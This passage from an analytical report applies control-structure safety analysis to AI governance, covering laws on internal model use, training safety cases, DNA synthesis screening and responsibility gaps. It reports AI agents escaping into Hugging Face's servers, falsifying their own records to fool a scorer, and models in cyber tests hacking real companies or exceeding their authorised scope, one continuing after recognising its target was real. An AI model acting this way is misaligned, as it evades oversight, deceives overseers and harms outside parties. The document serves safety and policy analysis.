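The EU's AI Act ties most duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time as part of a business. The act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Purely internal use generally doesn't count as placing on the market, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model in the Hugging Face incident, so it probably fell outside these duties.

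However, a model can influence products without being released itself. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the research model might have contributed to commercial ones, for instance by generating training data. If a developer uses an unreleased model that way, an analyst who starts with the commercial model will miss the source of some of its behavior.

The EU learns about some models before release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at chosen points during development. This gives the AI Office a reason to ask about training, but the code concerns models headed for the market, so it may not help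 with a prototype that the developer doesn't plan to release.

California's SB 53 applies before public release, because a company can become a frontier developer under the law as soon as it begins training a sufficiently large model. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

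SB 53's feedback on internal use is slow and has gaps. The quarterly summaries that developers send to the state could not have helped in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. The faster duty to report incidents covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. OpenAI could argue that this didn't meet the standard, so the law might not have required a report.

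California can still act after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state has sued OpenAI and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. A lawsuit is too slow to control an agent, but the prospect of one may influence how a developer sets up its next test.

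New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 centered on the release decision, because it would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York has since amended the act to follow SB 53 closely, dropping this ban but adding duties that concern internal use. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

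### Regulating the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose choosing whom to regulate by characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research, instead of by a threshold for each model. The regulator could then examine the company's security, testing and internal use of its models without first deciding whether a particular model was close enough to release, or large enough, to be covered.

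Treating the developer as the controlled process suits the July incident, which involved a commercial model and a research prototype on shared infrastructure. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of OpenAI's internal service. An inspector responsible for only one of the models might have missed how the others contributed. An inspector responsible for the developer could ask who was in charge of the infrastructure that all of them used.

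Under the proposal, a small company could produce a dangerous model without spending enough to come under the rules, while a large one could face inspections of harmless projects. Regulators would still need to examine individual models, because a well-run company can make one that behaves badly. SB 53 bases its requirements on both the company and the model. Its fullest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a sufficiently large model.

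### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a control action well before release. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI describes full safety cases for AI as an aspiration, because more capable models may behave in ways that are hard to predict.

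*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese account of the guidelines, explains how the process would work. The document has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors what it does. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

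The dissent gives the reviewers feedback that the training team might not volunteer, and the veto prevents a majority from overruling one worried reviewer. The automatic pause protects against an alert that everyone ignores, but it might not have helped on June 27, because the staff responded to that alert and then decided to let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause unless they can show the alert is false addresses that mistake more directly.

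Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a company that wants to finish a model has a reason to accept a weak argument. Outside evaluators may make it harder to do so. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models and data. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The announced arrangement gives the evaluators feedback but no stated authority to stop a run, so the analyst should draw them as a source of information for the board, regulators and the public. If one of those bodies is expected to act on a warning, the control structure also needs a control action for that body.

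### What an early start costs

The earlier the control structure begins, the less anyone knows about the model. Nobody can test a model before the training run that produces it, and its abilities and habits change during the run, so a good result one week may not hold the next. For this reason, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, when it is less certain how a model will behave. A safety constraint for training should therefore govern what the model can reach, because "the model must have no live internet access" is easier to check during training than "the model must not want to break out". OpenAI now considers restricting internet access in this way the responsible way to train frontier models.

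Oversight of training also requires confidential information. Competitors can use test data, training methods and transcripts, and thieves can exploit details of weak security. OpenAI showed METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but let the published report quote no more than 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. A regulator that received such records from every developer would become an attractive target for theft. If the analyst adds a feedback channel for training data, the list of losses should include a leak from the regulator, and the regulator should collect only what it needs to check a constraint.

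The burden on research can be substantial. OpenAI's stricter security caused significant delays, and in August many of its research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some research intended to make models safer also had to wait. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. A university group running hundreds of small experiments could hardly produce a safety case for each one.

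These costs are a good reason to match the controls to what a model can do and reach. OpenAI's monitoring rule covers training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could use a similar trigger and require the strictest controls only when a capable model can run code or contact other systems. A small model that only labels stored images would need far less attention. The developer should check whether the trigger applies before giving a model any new access, since connecting one more service can make a harmless experiment dangerous long before anyone considers a release.

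## DNA synthesis screening and other defenses outside the AI industry

The controls examined so far act on AI models or on the people who build, supply and use them. But a dangerous answer from a model doesn't hurt anyone until someone acts on it. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon still needs genetic material and laboratory skill, and someone who learns of a software flaw still needs a computer with that flaw. Companies that make DNA to order and programmers who repair software may therefore be able to prevent a loss after an AI developer's safeguards fail, even though they take no instructions from the developer.

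### From dangerous advice to a dangerous delivery

Suppose a man with no legitimate reason to handle a dangerous virus asks a model how to obtain its genetic material. With the boundary around the developer, the hazard might read:

> *Developer only*: A model gives dangerous biological help.

The analyst then has to assume that DNA synthesis providers will make whatever anyone orders. The developer can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban users, but to be safe it may have to refuse many ordinary biologists.

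> *Developer and DNA providers*: A provider makes a dangerous sequence and delivers it to someone with no legitimate use for it.

The wider hazard includes the words "no legitimate use" because vaccine researchers sometimes need such sequences. It also covers people the developer could never have stopped, such as someone who used another company's open-weight model or a textbook. A DNA synthesis provider's refusal works against these people too, because it doesn't depend on where the customer got the idea.

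The first hazard should stay on the list, because some biological harm doesn't require ordering synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University similarly worries that US policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves other routes to dangerous pathogens open. Her comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a news report in *Science*.

### Screening as a control loop

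Private companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s for providers to use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the process from the point of view of a company that makes synthetic DNA. The provider first checks the sequence. If it finds a cause for concern, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. As a control loop, screening has five steps:

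| Step | What happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The customer sends a sequence and personal details. | The customer gives a false identity. |
| Sequence check | Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. | The software doesn't recognize a dangerous sequence. |
| Customer check | Staff investigate who wants the DNA and why. | Staff approve a front company or turn away a small but genuine laboratory. |
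| Decision | The provider makes the DNA or refuses. | The provider ships too early, or delays a vaccine team during an outbreak. |
| Report | The provider tells the authorities about a suspicious order. | Nobody reports it, and the customer tries elsewhere. |

DNA synthesis providers do well on the graded test of control. They have the authority to refuse an order, they can see what the customer is ordering, and they keep the DNA until they decide. A slow decision delays the customer's order but doesn't release anything dangerous, whereas an AI developer that is slow to ban an account lets the misuse continue.

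The loop is weaker when a laboratory owns a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. No outside company handles the order, so the machine has to block a job until somebody has screened it.

### Why average coverage is the wrong measure

Suppose 80 percent of orders go to providers that screen, and their screening catches 97 percent of the dangerous ones. If dangerous orders are spread among providers at random, the share that gets through is:

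1 − (0.80 × 0.97) = 0.224, or 22.4 percent

Out of 1,000 dangerous DNA orders, 200 go to firms that don't screen and 24 get past the screening at firms that do. Perfect screening software would stop those 24 but not the 200.

A buyer who deliberately picks a firm that doesn't screen gets the order filled every time. Raising coverage to 95 percent of orders would cut the figure for a buyer who picks at random to about 8 percent, but it wouldn't affect the deliberate buyer as long as they could still find a firm that doesn't screen. The average is a reasonable measure of protection against customers who order something dangerous by accident. For an adversary, the analyst should ask whether any provider the adversary can reach would fill the order.

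DNA synthesis providers that skip screening may be able to stay in business because of market competition. Gammack points out that screening costs money and delays orders, so a provider that skips it may win the customer.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of DNA synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. This goal counts each provider equally, though some may handle far more orders than others, and meeting it could still leave almost one in five not doing both. But Sentinel Bio also wants to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which providers would let an order through.

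Uncertainty helps, especially if providers report suspicious orders. A buyer who has to guess has a 22.4 percent chance with the first order in the example. With three independent guesses, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.776³ ≈ 0.53

If the first refusal leads to a report and the police act on it immediately, the buyer never makes a second attempt. An analyst who modeled each provider separately would miss this benefit, because the report protects the other providers.

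### What the law requires

The White House issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm their customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

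The government is phasing in the policy and expects it to take full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Gronvall notes that the policy's rules for benchtop machines apply only to new machines and don't require manufacturers to take back those already in use.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make providers screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover every provider selling to US customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. A separate House bill, introduced on August 31, went to committee. In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to combine the two bills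 and pass the result early in its next term.

The legal position is less firm in Europe. The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes duties for providers, but it isn't binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. An analyst shouldn't treat either document as an enforceable control. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could still spread screening abroad, because foreign providers want access to American customers. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) still described most screening as voluntary and uneven.

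### Testing the software against AI designs

Screening software has mostly checked for sequences that resemble known threats. AI tools for designing proteins make this less reliable because they can propose a sequence that looks unfamiliar but might work like a known threat.

A team from Microsoft and other organizations, including some in the screening field, tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025). They used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins on a computer, then checked whether screening software would flag the genes for them. The software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team started from 72 proteins under legal control, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The 100% in that headline applies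 to versions of a single toxin, so it isn't the overall failure rate.

The team then worked with the software's makers on an update. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the sequences the team considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

The 97 percent figure is a limited measure of safety. The designs were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. Some of the missed 3 percent may be harmless, but a provider that hasn't installed the update gets none of the improvement. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre added that the software looks for known proteins of concern. Predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is harder.

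How the team found and fixed the flaw matters as much to an analyst as the percentage. People who understood AI design tools gave feedback to the maintainers of screening software, who then changed it. Microsoft calls this a "cybersecurity-style response". But the work began around October 2023, two years before publication, and AI tools kept improving during that time. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that newer AI abilities may require further patches. A single study can't supply this feedback indefinitely, so the control structure needs someone responsible for repeating the test whenever design tools improve.

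### Where laboratory skill still limits harm

A buyer who obtains genetic material still has to do laboratory work to use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 AI models with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from a known sequence.

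Few people in either group completed the main series of tasks:

- With AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded, or 5.2 percent.
- With the internet alone, 5 of 76 succeeded, or 6.6 percent.

The difference is well within what chance could produce, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

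Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that wrong advice explained some of the failures in one task. Only 29 people in the AI group began the hands-on part with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded, which suggests that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the original result implied. The researchers also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

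The trial therefore supports treating laboratory skill as a barrier for novices who used AI in mid-2025, but it doesn't support assuming that the barrier will last. It can't show whether DNA screening works, because the organizers supplied the materials and participants never had to get an order past a provider.

Nobody is responsible for keeping beginners unskilled, so their lack of skill is best modeled as a condition of the environment that may change for the worse, like the town that grows toward the chemical plant in Leveson's example. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on this barrier. An analyst can cite the barrier to explain why harm hasn't happened yet, but shouldn't use it to justify weaker safeguards on the next model.

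### Software maintainers as an outside defense

The choice of boundary also changes the hazard in software repair. If the boundary includes only the AI developer, the hazard is that its model helps someone find and exploit a flaw. If it also includes software maintainers and hospitals, the hazard is that a hospital runs software that attackers can exploit. The analyst can then trace the repair from the person who reports the flaw to the maintainer who writes a patch and the hospital that installs it.

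The last step, installing the patch, is easy to overlook. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw nearly two months before the attack, but many organizations were still running unpatched computers.

AI can also overload the maintainers. Suppose a developer's model finds 300 possible flaws a month in a free program that many hospitals use, and the program's volunteers can check 60. The backlog grows by:

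300 − 60 = 240 reports a month

After six months, the maintainers have a backlog of 1,440 reports, which may include the most dangerous flaw. The developer has given them more feedback than they can use. It could help more by confirming each flaw, ranking the reports by severity and attaching a tested patch to each.

The volunteers who maintain open-source software haven't promised to repair its flaws. Their licenses typically offer no warranty, and they can stop work at any time. An AI developer that releases a model with strong hacking abilities, assuming maintainers will repair the flaws first, is relying on them to meet a deadline they never agreed to.

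### Who has agreed to keep the defense working

Including outside defenders in the control structure can reveal inexpensive improvements. A developer that bans an account for trying to design a toxin might warn the authorities, who could alert DNA providers. A provider that receives a suspicious order might tell the authorities that the customer mentioned using an AI model. An analyst who leaves providers out of the control structure has no reason to notice that no channel exists for these messages. Monrad and colleagues want to develop ways of passing such signals to law enforcement, which they see as an increasingly important complement to refusals. The messages would also expose some innocent researchers to suspicion, so the list of losses should include that harm.

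AI companies recognize that they benefit from screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for laws that require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The cost would fall mainly on other companies, although leaders of American DNA providers also signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered to fund outside defenses, committing up to £200 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the UK, on top of £100 million from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

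The danger is that a developer will treat these defenses as part of its own safety margin. Suppose its safeguards fail to stop 10 percent of serious attempts to get biological help. It might multiply this by the 22.4 percent of random dangerous orders that get past screening:

0.10 × 0.224 = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percent

The developer could then argue for relaxing its refusals, but the calculation assumes that users choose providers at random and that the two defenses fail independently. For users who know a firm that doesn't screen, the figure is still 10 percent. The failures may also be linked, since a model that gives harmful biological help might also help someone defeat the screening. Providers may be assuming that AI developers have prevented their models from giving that help.

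A developer relying on American screening would also have been relying on unsettled rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the existing framework. A stricter screening standard was due to start on October 13, 2026, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported 11 days beforehand that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. About three weeks after the standard was due to start, the White House replaced the whole framework. NTI notes that this was 15 months after the order's deadline.

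The new policy is a firmer commitment, but a future administration can change it, and NIST's duties depend on funding. Hardly anyone works on some parts of the defense. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop synthesizers necessary to their goals, but they know of nobody who works on it full-time. They also say they may give screening lower priority if it becomes less robust than they hoped. That is sensible for a funder, but it means a developer can't assume that even the strongest supporters of screening will always maintain it.

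The control structure should include outside defenders despite these weaknesses, just as it should include foreign developers despite weak links to them. But a developer should count an outside defense toward its own safety margin only if somebody has agreed to maintain the defense, test it and tell the developer when it weakens. The interface assumption should name that person or organization. A developer that relaxes a refusal because of such a defense also needs a plan to restore the refusal quickly. If it has published the AI model's weights, it can't restore refusals in the copies, so its release decision should count only defenses that somebody will maintain for as long as people can use those copies.

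## Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

An AI developer might relax its safeguards because DNA providers screen their orders. If nobody has agreed to maintain that screening, nobody is responsible for a defense that people's safety depends on. Where an analyst draws the system boundary affects whether the control structure helps them find omissions like this, and whether it makes someone look responsible for a failure they couldn't have prevented.

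### How a diagram assigns responsibility

In a control structure, only the actors inside the boundary have responsibilities. An analysis that includes the hospital contractor might contain the line "the contractor gives administrator rights to an unsupervised agent". If the analyst leaves the contractor out, that line becomes "some customers give agents too many rights", and the developer is the only company with anything to correct.

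Readers can easily mistake such a list for a verdict, because they may confuse causing a loss, being able to prevent it, having a legal duty to prevent it and deserving blame for it. In the hospital example, a false "backup complete" message misled the engineer into approving a deletion. The engineer's approval and the programmer's work on the message both helped cause the loss. The programmer could have prevented it easily, while the engineer could have done so only by distrusting the screen. The contractor may have had the legal duty to keep the records recoverable, depending on its agreement with the hospital. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what they knew and what they could reasonably have done.

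STPA is mainly about who can prevent a loss. The responsibilities in a control structure are often proposals about who should do what, so they don't prove that anyone had a legal duty or deserves blame.

### Many hands and machines that learn

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. He thought that citizens could still hold individual officials responsible for their part. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computer systems raise the same problem, because groups of people build them, often using code that other organizations wrote.

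Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since become harder. An AI product may now depend on several companies, each of which keeps running its own component as a service. Typically, none of them controls the whole chain.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could have predicted and changed what it did. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stuck upstairs, and he misses a meeting. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its traditional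 ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

In this analysis, a responsibility gap is a safety constraint that no actor in the modeled control structure has both the duty and the means to enforce. Such a gap can arise without a learning machine or many contributors, and assigning someone the job can often close it. The definition here concerns who can prevent harm, whereas Matthias is mainly concerned with whom people may justly hold responsible afterward. A developer may be unable to predict what an AI model in training will try, which is the problem Matthias describes, but still be able to keep the model off the internet.

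### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator closest to an accident can take the blame for it, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system was signaling the valve to open. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. They had the duty and the authority to keep the reactor cool, but the designers had given them misleading feedback.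 Many accounts of the accident nonetheless emphasized the operators' errors.

The same can happen to an organization. If a contract makes a small company responsible for the safety of a model it can neither inspect nor change, the developer can use the contract to blame that company after an accident.

### A test for each safety constraint

Elish's case suggests a test. For each safety constraint, the analyst asks whether any actor has:

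- a duty to enforce it, from a law, a contract or an assigned job
- the authority to act
- the feedback to know when action is needed
- the time to act before the harm

An actor's means are its authority, feedback and time, the same qualities that the graded test of control measures. A constraint has a responsibility gap if no actor has both the duty and the means to enforce it. An actor with the duty but not the means is a potential crumple zone. The best candidate to close a gap is often an actor that has the means but no duty.

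A constraint can have both a responsibility gap and misplaced blame. Suppose a hospital makes its night nurse responsible for noticing when the maintenance agent misbehaves but gives her no way to see what the agent is doing. If nobody else has the job, the constraint has a gap, and the nurse is a potential crumple zone because she could be blamed for failures she had no way to notice. The hospital could show her the agent's activity or give the duty to the contractor, which already has the logs.

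A company could abuse the test by never looking at its logs and then claiming it lacked feedback. The analyst should therefore count any feedback an actor could have obtained with reasonable effort. People will disagree about how much effort is reasonable, especially after an accident, so the analyst should state the standard before applying it.

### The tests at Irregular

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests the hacking abilities of AI models before their developers release them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had entered outsiders' systems during tests involving Irregular. These cases are separate from the Hugging Face incident.

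Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. The models had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

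The companies give different explanations for the incidents. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesperson attributed the company's incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that precautions on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May after mistaking them for authorized targets.

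Irregular also says the internet access was unintentional. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to human oversight in a background check that missed a little-known website. The company also wants a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited human error and time pressure and said the controls meant to isolate the tests had been misconfigured.

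Suppose an analyst draws the boundary around one developer and leaves its contractor, Irregular, outside. The network that Irregular left open is then a disturbance from the environment. STPA requires the analyst to assume the worst about the environment, so the developer should have planned for a contractor that leaves the network open, for instance by checking the connection itself. Applied properly, this boundary therefore gives the developer more to do, though a casual reader may conclude that the developer was unlucky in its contractor. With this boundary, the analyst cannot examine why Irregular made the mistake.

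With Irregular and the developer both inside, the analyst can apply the test to several constraints. For Anthropic's incidents, the public accounts support these answers:

| Safety constraint | Who had the duty? | Who had the means? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach computers outside the test. | Both companies expected isolation, but their contract is not public. | Both could have checked the connections before testing. |
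| Somebody stops a run that reaches a real system. | The accounts name nobody. | Both could stop tests, but neither was monitoring closely enough to notice. |
| The model stops when it has evidence that its target is real. | Anthropic accepts this as a goal for its models. | Anthropic can train the model, though training may not work every time. |
| Outsiders learn quickly that a model has entered their systems. | The accounts name nobody. | Either company could send a warning once it knew. |

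The table doesn't show that either company broke a legal duty. An unpublished contract might assign the network check to Irregular, to Anthropic or to both. Until the contract is public, the analyst should record "duty not established" and not treat either company as at fault.

An analyst who blames only "misconfiguration" would miss the constraint on the model's own behavior. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Opus 4.7 recognized that the system was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped its attack on another company when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. Assigning responsibility for enforcing that constraint is useful only if it goes to Anthropic, because Irregular can't retrain Claude.

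Monitoring shows how a duty could turn into a crumple zone. Anthropic found six runs that had entered outside systems among the 141,006 it reviewed. Someone who read 500 of those transcripts at random would have had only a small chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 500 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.02, or 2 percent

Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. If one employee had to read 2,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, it would take about 333 hours. None of the accounts mentions such an employee, but a company that created the job and then blamed its holder for a missed break-in would be blaming someone who never had time to prevent it. Blocking the connection would protect outsiders better because it doesn't depend on anybody spotting a rare event.

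The affected companies could also attract misplaced blame. Irregular points out that the website with the matching name lacked several common security practices. Its owner may well have had the duty and the means to protect it against basic attacks, but had no way to keep the test isolated. These are separate constraints, and failing to meet the first wouldn't make the owner responsible for the second.

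Nobody promptly told the affected companies about the incidents. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began notifying the companies on July 27, at least twelve weeks later. Neither of the two companies it had reached by July 30 had noticed the activity.

### The choice to allow internet access

Deciding that a test needs the internet is different from closing the network or leaving it open by mistake. In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had named the networks the models could attack but had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet.

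In the AISI test, the access was intentional and the models still exceeded their authorization. An analyst who modeled only the wrong network setting at Irregular might miss this and conclude that correct settings would solve the problem. The control structure should therefore include the decision to allow access and someone responsible for limiting what the model can reach. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

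Irregular still argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and a test that underestimates a model's capabilities could lead a developer to release it with weak safeguards. The analyst should also include the loss from such a release, because otherwise banning all internet access will look like the obvious answer.

Including the contractor also reveals a link among competing developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* says that Irregular informed Google at the end of July, while The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google detected the incidents in July. This disagreement matters because if Google depended on Irregular for the warning, Google's own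 feedback was missing. The disagreement would look minor in a model of Google alone.

The public learned more slowly. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In an account published later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. Google confirmed its incidents only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to Qazinform, Google had thought public disclosure was unnecessary because its safety mechanisms ultimately stopped the model. No account names anyone who was responsible for telling the public how many incidents there had been.

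### How contracts move duties without moving control

A contract can give a company a duty without giving it the access, information and staff that control requires. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large AI providers offer smaller customers standard contracts while keeping the models on their own servers. A customer has little power to negotiate because the provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer's product may stop working without the provider. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers structure these relationships to keep control while reducing their legal risk.

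In the hospital example, the developer's contract might make the contractor responsible for every command the agent issues. The contractor can meet part of that duty by limiting which passwords the agent has, but it can't examine the model's training or find out whether last night's update made the model more likely to delete backups. The contract would therefore make the contractor responsible for dangers that come from the model itself, even though the developer still controls them.

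The contractor may not know who else is involved. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its own supply chain. A company may know its direct supplier but not the supplier's supplier, so it can't tell where a problem began. Researchers have the same difficulty, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on how these companies are connected as relatively underdeveloped.

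A better contract can provide feedback as well as assign a duty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a promise that a test is isolated is not evidence that it is. The commentary recommends that testing companies keep a dated record of each run's network access and be required to notify a customer about a serious defect in any setup the customer had used, even if they found it during another customer's test. The customer could then demand to know which of its past tests were affected.

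*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is close to the duty-and-means test, but the analyst still has to separate an actor's contribution from its ability to prevent harm. A company that sells a defective component contributes to a loss, but may be unable to prevent it once the component is in use.

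### The least-cost avoider

Lawyers sometimes ask who could have avoided an accident most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law makes the cheapest avoider pay for the accident, that person has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

Suppose a weak password lets a model under test enter a website. The website's owner could have fixed the password for $50, while the testing company could have closed its network for $1,000. The owner looks like the cheaper avoider. But one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one, and nobody could have known in advance which site it would enter. Protecting them all would cost:

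9,000 × $50 = $450,000

Closing the network is far cheaper, so the testing company is the least-cost avoider in this example.

STAMP asks a different question. It looks for everyone whose control is needed to enforce a constraint, and it may give duties to several of them even if one could act more cheaply. Suppose an open network would lead to a break-in in one test out of 100, and each break-in would cost outsiders $1 million. The testing company's $1,000 check prevents 90 percent of these. The remaining expected loss per test is:

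0.01 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

By this reasoning, a $4,000 check by the developer isn't worth the money. A STAMP analyst might still recommend it because the constraint is that no test may reach an outside system. If a break-in could shut down a hospital and cost $100 million, the remaining expected loss would be $100,000, and a cost analyst would also want the developer's check. The two approaches therefore disagree most about modest losses, where STAMP analysts need some other way to decide how much prevention is enough.

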